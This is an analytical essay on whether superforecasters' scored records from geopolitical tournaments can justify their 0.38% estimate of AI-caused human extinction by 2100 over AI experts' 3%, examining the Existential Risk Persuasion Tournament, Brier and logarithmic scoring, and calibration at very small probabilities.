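# Whether Superforecasters' Track Records Can Support AI Extinction Estimates Below One Percent

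## The two estimates and how forecasting skill is measured

The Forecasting Research Institute, led by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise on threats to humanity, from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are people who ranked among the most accurate forecasters in earlier scored tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year. Domain experts are specialists in one of the risks, regardless of their forecasting record. The median superforecaster put the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

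Because of this gap, anyone who multiplies the probability of extinction by the harm it would cause gets a result eight times larger with the experts' figure than with the superforecasters'. The choice of group has also mattered for another of the tournament's risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) used the XPT forecasts of biological catastrophe to estimate whether scientific research does more good than harm, and many of its results depended on which group's forecasts it used.

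### The tournament

Williams, in a post written with the institute, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Hadshar reverses the two numbers in a companion post on the AI results, but the table there shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so 89 must be the right count for superforecasters. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risk, or on existential risk in general.

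The institute recruited its experts by writing to people in university labs, companies and think tanks and asking them to pass the invitation on. Research assistants then sorted the roughly 500 applications. The experts were therefore not a random sample of any defined population, and Karger called them a convenience sample in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that, according to the full report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction from AI is common in that movement, so this difference could have pushed the experts' figure up. Other kinds of selection could have worked the opposite way. Karger suspected that some of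 the most worried specialists had no time for a 50-hour tournament, and three superforecasters told him they were staying out because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The net effect of these kinds of selection on the estimates is unknown.

Participants worked through four stages on an online platform. They first recorded their forecasts privately. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, and everyone could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team reviewed other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in all. Clancy counts 59 questions. Everyone had to answer those about extinction and catastrophe, and each person also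 received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024.

The institute set aside funds to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 based on the accuracy of short-run forecasts. It also paid prizes to participants whose explanations their teammates voted most useful. Because a bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, on the long-run questions participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned money for getting that right (a test of intersubjective accuracy). The headline figures of 0.38% and 3% instead come from what participants said they themselves believed, and, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, those answers carried no reward.

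The AI questions defined both outcomes strictly. Extinction meant that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by the given date. Catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years (about 800 million people at the 2022 population). If AI systems took lasting control of the world but left most people alive, that would count as neither. The 5,000 threshold alone probably lowered the forecasts, since teams that explained low forecasts pointed to uncontacted tribes and desert populations, whom an AI would have little reason to hunt down.

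### The figures

Hadshar reports these medians, from 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts (29 on extinction):

| Outcome caused by AI | By | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median for catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about 7 times for 2050 and a little under 6 times for 2100. The gap in percentage points grows over the same horizons, from a third of a point to almost ten. The superforecasters went as low as 0.0001%, or one in a million, on extinction by 2030, while the experts gave 0.02%.

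Secondary accounts sometimes confuse these numbers with the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Even Karger quoted the any-cause figures as the AI result at one point in the interview.

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, near 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. Karger takes this as a sign that experts do not inflate small probabilities in general. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because both groups could base their asteroid estimates on millions of years of data. Their agreement is of little help in judging how either group estimates risks without such data.

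The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. After the tournament, 78 of them answered a further survey, and the median tournament forecast among those 78 was 0.225%, so leaving out ten people lowered the group's figure by two fifths. Among the AI experts who answered the survey, the median tournament forecast was 2% instead of 3%. The survey also asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that is cheap and can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%. Some of the superforecasters' low figure therefore reflects doubt that such systems will arrive in time, but most of the disagreement remains when both groups assume they will.

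Four months of debate changed the forecasts less than the organisers had hoped. Between the private first forecasts and the final ones, the superforecasters' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Both medians fell, so the superforecasters ended slightly further from the experts' initial median. Karger put little weight on this convergence. Outside news may have reassured the experts, and many of them dropped out before the end. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The quality of the debate also varied, and Karger likened the worst of it to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues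 (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that neither group had materially influenced the other.

### How superforecasters earned the title

The name comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Several teams competed to put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world affairs. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Mellers and colleagues credit the win to the project's strategy of grouping its top performers into elite teams each year. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, these teams came from the most accurate 2% of the previous year's forecasters.

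Some of any year's top scorers are lucky, so a group picked for its scores would normally fall back toward the average the next year. Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters did not fall back in either of two consecutive years. They stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, so luck does not account for their record. The proposed explanation is a mixture of ability, acquired skill, motivation and the stimulus of working among other good forecasters, which would make superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created".

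The superforecasters' track record comes from a narrower set of questions. AI Impacts reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. A typical one was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions to which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. This suits a contest, since questions with obvious answers do little to separate strong forecasters from weak ones, but it also means the contest produced little evidence about probabilities outside that range. Similarly, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of what researchers know about forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

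A few XPT participants have doubted that everyone in the superforecaster group met the original standard. One, whom a reader quotes in the comments under Hadshar's post, believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster by mistake. Another thought the selection had not been very strict. These recollections are anonymous. Karger describes the group as forecasters whom Tetlock's earlier research had identified, and there is no strong reason to doubt this about most of them.

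### Calibration, discrimination and scores

A good forecasting record combines two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

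Suppose that three forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and that 50 of the events happen. Anna says 50% every time. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless, because they do not distinguish one question from another. Ben sorts the questions into two piles of 50 and says 80% for each question in the first pile and 20% for each in the second. In the first pile, 40 of the events happen, and in the second, 10 do. Ben is calibrated, and he also discriminates between more and less likely events. Carla sorts the questions into the same piles but says 95% and 5%. She discriminates as well as Ben does, but she is overconfident.

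A scoring rule grades such forecasts. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the candidate loses. IARPA used Brier's original version, which adds the squared differences for both possible outcomes and so doubles these scores to 0.18 and 0.98. Both versions rank forecasters the same way on yes-or-no questions.

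The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better. The same 70% forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the candidate wins and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if the candidate loses.

Over the 100 questions the three forecasters average as follows:

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
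| Anna | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Ben | 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Carla | 95% and 5% | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The differences in Brier score come from discrimination and calibration. Half the events happened, so a forecaster who cannot tell the questions apart can score no better than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is Anna's score. In Ben's two piles the events happened 80% and 20% of the time, each 0.3 away from the overall rate of one half, so his discrimination lowers his score by 0.3² = 0.09. Carla gets the same reduction, but also a calibration penalty of (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225. Her lead over Anna is three quarters of Ben's by the Brier score, but only about a quarter of his by the logarithmic score. The Brier penalty for a single forecast can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty rises without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero.

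Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second falls to its minimum of zero when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% but says 90% to sound decisive raises their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25, and their expected logarithmic score from 0.61 to 0.76. If misreporting a belief could improve the expected score, forecasters might score well by bluffing or being too cautious, and it would be hard to treat their records as evidence about their judgement.

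A score still means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Ben's 0.16 would be good for predicting close elections but poor for predicting whether the sun will rise. Superforecasters earned their title by scoring better than other people on the same questions.

An extinction probability of 0.38% is well below the 10% to 90% range of those questions, and it covers 78 years rather than months. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and two co-authors, 2022), written before the tournament began, described the subject as one of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported that the two groups scored almost equally on the first 38 short-run questions to resolve, but the extinction forecasts remain unscored. What does a good record on mid-range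 questions about the coming year show about a figure like 0.38%?

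## The argument from superforecasters' track record

People who favour the lower figure answer that a good record shows good judgement, and that good judgement keeps working when the subject changes. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Superforecasters have a better scored record than domain experts.
2. They earned it through general habits of judgement, which do not depend on special knowledge of a topic.
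3. Those habits also produce good estimates of very small probabilities.
4. They also work for AI, and for events decades away.
5. AI experts have no comparable record, and no other advantage that would make up for the lack of one.

If all five hold, then the lower estimate deserves more trust when the two groups disagree about extinction from AI.

The argument does not require superforecasters to know as much about AI as the experts do. By the end of the tournament, they had heard the experts' reasons for worry and only had to turn them into a probability. In *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, an online debate about deferring to superforecasters, the participant in favour of deference argues that superforecasters have a very good record at this step and that most people are very bad at it.

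### The evidence behind each premise

Superforecasters clearly beat other forecasters in the IARPA tournaments, but the evidence that they beat domain experts is thinner. The two groups scored about equally on the XPT's first 38 resolved questions, and a commenter on the online debate describes the earlier evidence as sparse and pointing to rough parity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that simple algorithms did well on the XPT questions, partly because many asked about unlikely events that then did not happen. A tendency to give low probabilities would therefore have improved a forecaster's score even without much insight.

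The premise about general habits has better support. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), researchers randomly assigned participants either to receive about 30 minutes of training or to read popular articles about forecasting. The trained group then forecast more accurately, by a little over half a standard deviation. Half an hour is too short to learn much about world politics, so the training probably improved how people reasoned. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects. People who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, and expertise in the field did not help.

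The relevant evidence on very small probabilities is the mathematics of scoring and the few scored forecasts of rare events. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that there is very little research on whether people are accurate at such low probabilities. The evidence on AI and distant dates is the XPT's short-run questions about AI progress and a handful of studies that scored forecasts decades after people made them.

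Among XPT participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk. If the habits that make people accurate also led them to low estimates, the more accurate participants should have given lower estimates. The result is weak evidence against such a link, because 38 questions measure an individual's skill only roughly.

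The claim that AI experts lack a comparable record is mostly right. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, cautions that its respondents are not known to be skilled forecasters in general. Their answers shifted with the wording of the questions, and they disagreed so widely that few of them could have been close to the truth. It is harder to tell whether experts have some other advantage.

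### Three things the record might certify

Trusting the lower estimate could mean believing that 0.38% is about right, that the true risk is below 1%, or only that 0.38% is closer to the truth than 3%. The "true risk" here is the probability that a perfect reasoner would have given on the evidence available in 2022. How strong the premises must be depends on which of these claims the track record is meant to support.

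| Claim | Where the true risk must lie | What the record must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% is right to within a factor of two | 0.19% to 0.76% | Superforecasters make only small errors at this level, in either direction |
| The risk is below 1% | 0% to 1% | They do not underestimate such risks by more than a factor of 2.6 |
| 0.38% is closer than 3% | Below 1.69% | They estimate such risks better than the experts do |

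Each range contains the one above it, so each claim is harder to establish than the one below it. If the true risk is 0.01%, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38 times too high, but the risk is still below 1% and their estimate is still closer to it than 3% is. If the true risk is 1.3%, only the claim that their estimate is closer holds, since 0.38% is off by 0.92 percentage points and 3% by 1.7.

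The comparison also needs only weaker versions of the premises. It can hold even if superforecasters get much worse at forecasting smaller probabilities and more distant dates, as long as the experts get worse by at least as much. Showing that the risk is below 1% requires more, because both groups' estimates could be too low. Karger warned Rodriguez against assuming that the truth lies between the two estimates, and no history of beating experts could rule out that it lies above both. To establish that 0.38% is about right, a record would have to show that superforecasters are calibrated at probabilities that low, and the experts' record would then be irrelevant.

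The comparison looks less modest if distance is measured by ratios, as it is for anyone who multiplies the probability by the size of the loss. The halfway point between 0.38% and 3% is then 1.07%, the square root of their product. Anyone who is sure that the lower figure is closer by this measure must be almost as sure that the risk is below 1%. A history of usually beating experts cannot justify that much confidence, because at most it shows that the lower figure is more likely to be the closer one.

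### Clancy's defence of the lower estimates

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) examines biological risk, mainly from engineered pathogens. He used the XPT forecasts of superforecasters and biosecurity experts to work out what annual risk of extinction each group implied once such pathogens become easier to make. The experts' figure was about 140 times the superforecasters'. Clancy says he lacks the expertise to judge the arguments themselves, so he relies on indirect signs of which group is right. He puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four.

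He gives three reasons. One is that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. The others are a sign of pessimism among people with high estimates, and the track records of experts in earlier studies.

Answers to a question about natural disasters suggest that people worried about AI may be too pessimistic in general. Participants estimated the chance that an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other non-human cause would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI put it at 0.14%, and the least worried third at 0.01%. AI has no obvious connection to asteroids, so Clancy infers a general bias: either the worried are too pessimistic or the unworried are too optimistic. He thinks the first is more likely. People who exaggerate catastrophic risks might well become specialists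 in them, but he sees no reason for optimists to enter forecasting tournaments and do well. Superforecasters who are too optimistic in general also learn this when their forecasts fail, while experts may never get that correction.

The correlation probably shows that people's AI estimates partly reflect something unrelated to AI, but it is less clear that this is an error. Karger suggested to Rodriguez that people differ in how fragile they think the world is, and someone who expects societies to recover badly from shocks has a reason to give higher estimates for both asteroids and AI. The comparison is also between worried and unworried participants, not between experts and superforecasters. General pessimism cannot easily explain the gap between experts and superforecasters, because their median estimates for extinction from natural causes were almost identical.

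Clancy's point about optimists also has a possible answer. In the online debate, the participant who opposes deference argues that a forecaster who ignores rare disasters will score slightly better than one who allows for them, until a disaster happens, so scoring would select for people who neglect them. His opponent replies that if this effect were strong, practised forecasters would be worse than novices at long-range questions, which he finds implausible. The effect was probably small in the IARPA tournaments, because the organisers avoided questions with very unlikely answers. But this also means the tournaments could not correct a superforecaster who was too optimistic only about rare disasters.

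### How experts and generalists compare

Clancy draws his evidence on track records from two studies and calls it scant. In the first, which he cites as Rhys (2023), David Rhys Bernard asked academics, lay people and forecasters with excellent records to predict the results of seven randomised trials of development programmes. Participants saw each trial's early results, typically from two years in, and predicted the effect after five to ten years. Bernard describes the study in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, on the funding site Manifund.

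The forecasters and the academics did about equally well on single best guesses, but the forecasters did better on a logarithmic score that graded the whole range of results a person thought possible. This supports the track-record argument, which relies on a skill close to knowing how wide to make a range. However, all the groups were overconfident, the forecasters less than the others. Results fell outside their ranges more often than they expected, and people who are overconfident in this way tend to give surprises too little probability. The sample was also small. Bernard wanted 30 forecasters but recruited fewer, and the $1,100 he spent would have paid for about eleven at the planned rate. In the finished study, neither forecasters nor academics consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks.

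Clancy's other study included no superforecasters. Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014), in *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, brought together about a dozen specialists in terrorism, weapons and emerging technology. The specialists gave lower, middle and upper probabilities that each of 21 types of group or individual would carry out a biological attack in the coming decade. They considered a disgruntled scientist in the United States with access to pathogens the most likely attacker, at 31%.

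The sum of the 21 probabilities is the number of attacks the specialists should have expected. Clancy gets 1.23 from their lower estimates, 2.75 from the midpoints and 5.4 from the upper ones. Only one attack apparently took place between 2013 and 2022, so the lower estimates fit best. He connects this with the XPT, where the median superforecaster's estimate of biological risk was close to the 15th to 20th percentile of the experts' estimates.

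The difference between 2.75 and one could easily be due to chance. If every midpoint had been exactly right and the attacks were independent, there would still have been about a 21% probability of one attack or none. The count is also uncertain. START's research brief *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (2014) says the project was concerned with attacks intended to harm at least 50 people. If the one recorded attack fell below that threshold, the correct count is zero, which had a probability of only about 5% based on the midpoints.

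These specialists' numbers also seem to have been poor evidence about expert judgement in general. They spent part of the workshop inventing attack scenarios and playing the role of terrorists before they gave any probabilities, which could easily have made attacks seem more likely. Ackerman and colleagues themselves advised readers to use the probabilities to compare threats, not to estimate how likely an attack was. Still, giving more weight to the specialists with the most relevant expertise made the fit worse, raising the sum of the midpoints to 3.07.

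Experts did better in a study that Clancy does not discuss. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, specialists' Brier scores averaged 0.034 and other forecasters' averaged 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain.

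Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that made their field important. But on nuclear weapons, specialists overestimated the risk less than the other forecasters did. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters.

The study is small, with 15 nuclear specialists across the two rounds, and they beat well-educated generalists with no proven forecasting skill. Participants also answered in steps of ten percentage points, so the study cannot show how either group handles a risk below 1%. Nuclear specialists could learn from decades of successful and abandoned weapons programmes, but specialists in AI extinction have no past cases, so it is doubtful that they have the same advantage.

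### The case for frontier knowledge

The best argument for favoring the experts is that the world may be changing too fast for a track record from ordinary times to mean much. Superforecasters proved themselves on what Karger, in his interview with Rodriguez, called "regular geopolitical questions". For such questions, the recent past is usually a good guide, and a careful generalist can find the relevant facts in a few hours. If progress in AI depends on developments that only people at the frontier understand, such as how language models improve as they get larger, those people may foresee a change that the usual base rates would not predict. Karger offered this as a reason someone might defer to the experts, but he did not endorse either group.

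Clancy would reply that the experts had ample opportunity to share what they knew. He uses the forecasts that participants gave after the two groups had exchanged arguments, which should have reduced any advantage from simply knowing about more dangers. This reply is less convincing because many experts had left by then and the quality of the discussion was uneven.

A later project by the institute suggests that better discussion would not have closed the gap. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, who each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger judged that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments, yet the worried group still put the risk near 25% and the sceptics near 0.1%. A lack of information therefore seems a poor explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates. The experts could still have a feel for the technology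 that they cannot put into words, but that is very hard to test in advance.

### Who took part and who stayed

Both medians also depend on who agreed to forecast. Including the very worried specialists who were too busy to join would have raised the experts' median, and including the superforecasters who declined because they thought the risks negligible would have lowered theirs, so the gap would have been wider. Karger told Rodriguez that the missing specialists concerned him less, because the XPT experts' figures resembled those from earlier studies of expert opinion. The three superforecasters who told him why they declined could hardly have moved the median of a group of 89, though others may have declined without giving a reason.

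Selection into the field works in the other direction. If worry draws people into studying AI risk, specialists will be more worried than the evidence warrants, even if each of them reasons carefully. By their own account, 44% of the XPT's experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a broader survey of AI researchers, respondents who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. But people who think about a risk may also find good reasons to worry about it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the selection effect would be a reason to favour the superforecasters' estimates.

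The experts' higher dropout rate makes their figure even harder to interpret. Spending months on forecasting is normal for superforecasters but odd for most researchers, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone, which would have raised their median. If the most worried experts instead dropped out first, their departure lowered the median, and part of its fall from 6% to 3% came from a change in who was answering.

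The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two assessments of the tournament report in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Among other things, the evaluators asked for further statistical metrics and inference, which is reasonable given that there were only about 30 AI experts. This analysis would show how much the medians might have changed if the institute had recruited other people in the same way, but not how much they would have changed if people who were busy or dismissive, or who dropped out, had also answered.

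## What a scored record can show about probabilities below one percent

A larger and more representative sample of superforecasters would still not show whether they can estimate probabilities below one percent well. The track-record argument depends on this, because its third premise is that the habits that win forecasting tournaments also produce good estimates of very small probabilities. Calculations with the two scoring rules show how much evidence it would take to confirm that premise, and the tournaments produced very little of it.

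### Scoring 0.38% against 3%

Suppose that one forecaster gives an event 0.38% and another gives it 3%. Their scores depend on whether the event happens, and lower scores are better:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.000014 | 0.992 | 0.004 | 5.57 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.941 | 0.030 | 3.51 |

When the event does not happen, the lower forecast's Brier score is better by about 0.0009. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens beats one who gives it 60% by 0.07, nearly 80 times as much.

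The margin is also tiny compared with the differences in score that set superforecasters apart. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) analysed 764,448 forecasts that 1,718 people made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2013. Superforecasters' Brier scores averaged 0.090, compared with 0.154 for all forecasters. Someone who answered 3% instead of 0.38% on a long series of events that never happened would worsen their average by 0.0009, about a seventieth of that difference.

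The logarithmic score separates the two forecasts better. If the event does not happen, their scores differ by about a sixth as much as the scores of 60% and 70% forecasts for an event that does. Tetlock and two co-authors recommended logarithmic scoring for existential risks before the XPT began, partly because of this greater sensitivity. Their other reason was that forecasters who give 0% to an event that then happens receive an infinite logarithmic penalty, which they can never make up for on later questions as they could a Brier penalty. Several people in the Good Judgment Project gave 0% to events that happened, which is partly why Friedman and colleagues used the Brier score for their main results.

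### How many questions it would take

No scoring rule can extract more information than the outcomes contain. One way to measure that information is to compare the probabilities that the forecasts gave to an outcome. The lower forecast, 0.38%, gave a non-event a probability of 0.9962, and the higher forecast, 3%, gave it 0.97. A non-event therefore favours the lower forecast by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027. Someone who initially gave each forecast a 50% chance of being right would raise that to 50.7% for the lower one.

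These factors multiply across independent questions. Reaching odds of twenty to one in favour of the lower forecaster would take about 113 questions with the same pair of forecasts and no events. A single event would favour the higher forecaster by a factor of 7.9, cancelling out about 78 non-events. Even if 0.38% were the true probability on every question, there would be a 35% chance of at least one event in 113 questions. Allowing for such events, it would take roughly 160 questions on average to reach twenty to one.

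The number of questions needed also depends on what the record is meant to establish. The 113 questions are only enough to distinguish a rate of 0.38% from one of 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that events given 0.38% happen less than 1% of the time would take 299 questions without an event, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have only about a one-in-three chance of that result. Ruling out a true rate twice as high as the forecast would take about a thousand questions, and ruling out one half as high would take about four thousand. The IARPA tournaments had between 400 and 500 questions across all subjects, and few were meant to be about events this unlikely.

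The XPT's short-run questions cannot provide the missing evidence either. If the two forecasters had given these probabilities on all of the first 38 questions to resolve, and none of the events had happened, the odds in favour of the lower forecaster would still have been less than three to one. That calculation also assumes the questions are independent. A hundred questions about AI might all depend on whether progress speeds up, and would then provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

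Human extinction from AI is a single question, and asking it every year does not help because the yearly factors multiply to the same 1.027 by 2100. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, the four years since the tournament would have contributed a factor of about 1.001.

Nobody could score the question if extinction happened, so any score will be for a non-event, and the lower forecast will win whether or not it was the better one. This undermines the guarantee that makes a scoring rule proper, which is that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Forecasters who expect a score only if humanity survives would get their best score by answering 0%, whatever they believed.

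### Why calibration at 20% does not carry down to 0.38%

If rare events cannot supply the evidence, the track-record argument has to rely on superforecasters' results on ordinary questions. They are well calibrated on those questions, but that calibration may not hold below one percent, because an error too small to notice at 20% can be larger than the whole estimate at 0.38%.

If a group underestimated every probability by half a percentage point, events it forecast at 20% would happen 20.5% of the time. Over 1,000 such questions, chance alone moves the observed frequency by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction, which would hide the error. Detecting it reliably would take about 25,000 questions. The error would add 0.005², or 0.000025, to the group's average Brier score, which is too little to show on any leaderboard.

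At 0.38%, the same half-point error brings the true risk to 0.88%, which is still below 1% but more than twice the estimate, so the estimate is no longer about right. An error of a full percentage point would also be hard to notice at 20%, and here it would bring the risk to 1.38%, which is above 1% and, measured by ratios, closer to 3% than to 0.38%. If events instead happened slightly less often than the group's forecasts implied, the true risk could be close to zero, and 0.38% would be many times too high.

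A defender of the premise could object that calibration errors are unlikely to be the same size everywhere and may instead be proportional to the odds. A forecast of 20% corresponds to odds of one to four. If the true odds were always 10% higher than the group's, its 20% should have been 21.6% and its 0.38% should have been 0.42%, a difference that hardly matters. If the true odds were twice as high, its 20% should have been 33%, an error that would be easy to detect with 1,000 questions. If errors are proportional in this way, a good mid-range record would be strong evidence that small estimates are roughly right.

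The case for the premise therefore depends on whether errors shrink in proportion to the probability or stay a fixed size, and small errors of the two kinds look alike in the middle of the scale. Proportional errors are plausible when a forecaster weighs the evidence a little too lightly. A fixed error is more plausible when there is some constant chance of a mistake in the reasoning, such as overlooking a way the event could happen. That possibility is central to the dispute over unprecedented events.

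Discrimination, the other half of forecasting skill, does not solve the problem. *False Dichotomy Alert* gives rough figures for it. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers wrote the paper in reply to Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had dismissed superforecasting as a guide to extreme risks. On ordinary tournament questions, superforecasters who set their alarm threshold low enough to catch half of the events that happen also raise false alarms for 16% of the events that do not. For regular forecasters, the false-alarm rate is 31%.

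Suppose superforecasters keep all of this skill on rare events. If 38 of 10,000 possible events happen (0.38%), the superforecasters correctly warn about 19 of them and raise about 1,594 false alarms. An event they warn about therefore has a 1.2% chance of happening, compared with 0.23% for an event they do not warn about. If half of all events happened, the same warning would mean a 76% chance.

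In both cases, the alarm multiplies the odds of the event by about three. The results differ so much because the events happen at different rates to begin with. For most tournament questions, forecasters could estimate the rate from similar past cases. For extinction from AI, they had to choose a rate themselves, and skill at telling likely events from unlikely ones gives little assurance that they chose well.

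### How far down the record reaches

The tournaments did collect some very low forecasts. The organisers picked questions whose answers looked uncertain at the start, but as a deadline approached without the event happening, forecasters cut their probabilities toward zero. They could also enter zero, and on one question every superforecaster correctly answered 0%.

The finest scale that Friedman and colleagues report has 101 levels, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, which is too coarse for an estimate like 0.38%. Someone who believed 0.38% would have to answer either 0% or 1%.

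Their study tested whether the fine distinctions that forecasters made were worth anything. They divided the scale into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. If the scores got worse, the original numbers had contained information that rounding destroyed. They did this with several sets of bands that intelligence analysts use, including one with seven equal bands and a newer one with narrow bands at the extremes. The lowest band of each gave the following changes in Brier score:

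| Forecasts rounded | Replaced with | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 14% | about 7% | 25% worse | 79% worse | 146% worse |
| 0% to 5% | about 2.5% to 3% | 3.6% better | 0.4% worse | 27% worse |

The result for 0% to 14% is good evidence of skill at fairly low probabilities. When superforecasters said 1% instead of 7%, they usually had a reason. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities.

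But the gains largely disappear in the lower band, the relevant one here. Replacing every forecast between 0% and 5% with a figure close to the AI experts' 3% made almost no difference to superforecasters' accuracy on the median question. Their mean accuracy worsened, but neither change was statistically significant. For forecasters as a whole, rounding slightly improved accuracy. Friedman and colleagues say such improvements occur because rounding makes overconfident forecasts less extreme.

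The largest study of precision in these tournaments found no clear sign of the skill that the third premise requires. Superforecasters may still be able to tell 0.4% from 3%, because the test could easily miss a real skill. Few events happen at such low probabilities, and one surprise can outweigh many small gains.

The same data allow a rough check on the easiest low forecasts, those of 5% or less made within two weeks of a question's closing date, which the study calls "lay-ups." Superforecasters' lay-ups had a median score across questions of 0.0002, which is nearly perfect, but a mean of 0.119, which is worse than their average for all forecasts. A forecast of 5% or less scores at least 0.90 if the event happens, so the mean suggests that the event happened on roughly one in eight of the questions where any superforecaster made such a forecast.

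The failure rate per forecast was probably much lower than this, because the average counts each question equally, so one overconfident superforecaster counts as much as fifty who agreed on a correct forecast. Still, some superforecasters were nearly certain that an event would not happen within two weeks, and it did. Most of the evidence on low forecasts is also about short periods. The average forecast in the data came 72 days before its question was settled, and a judgement that a government will survive another ten days has little in common with one about the rest of the century.

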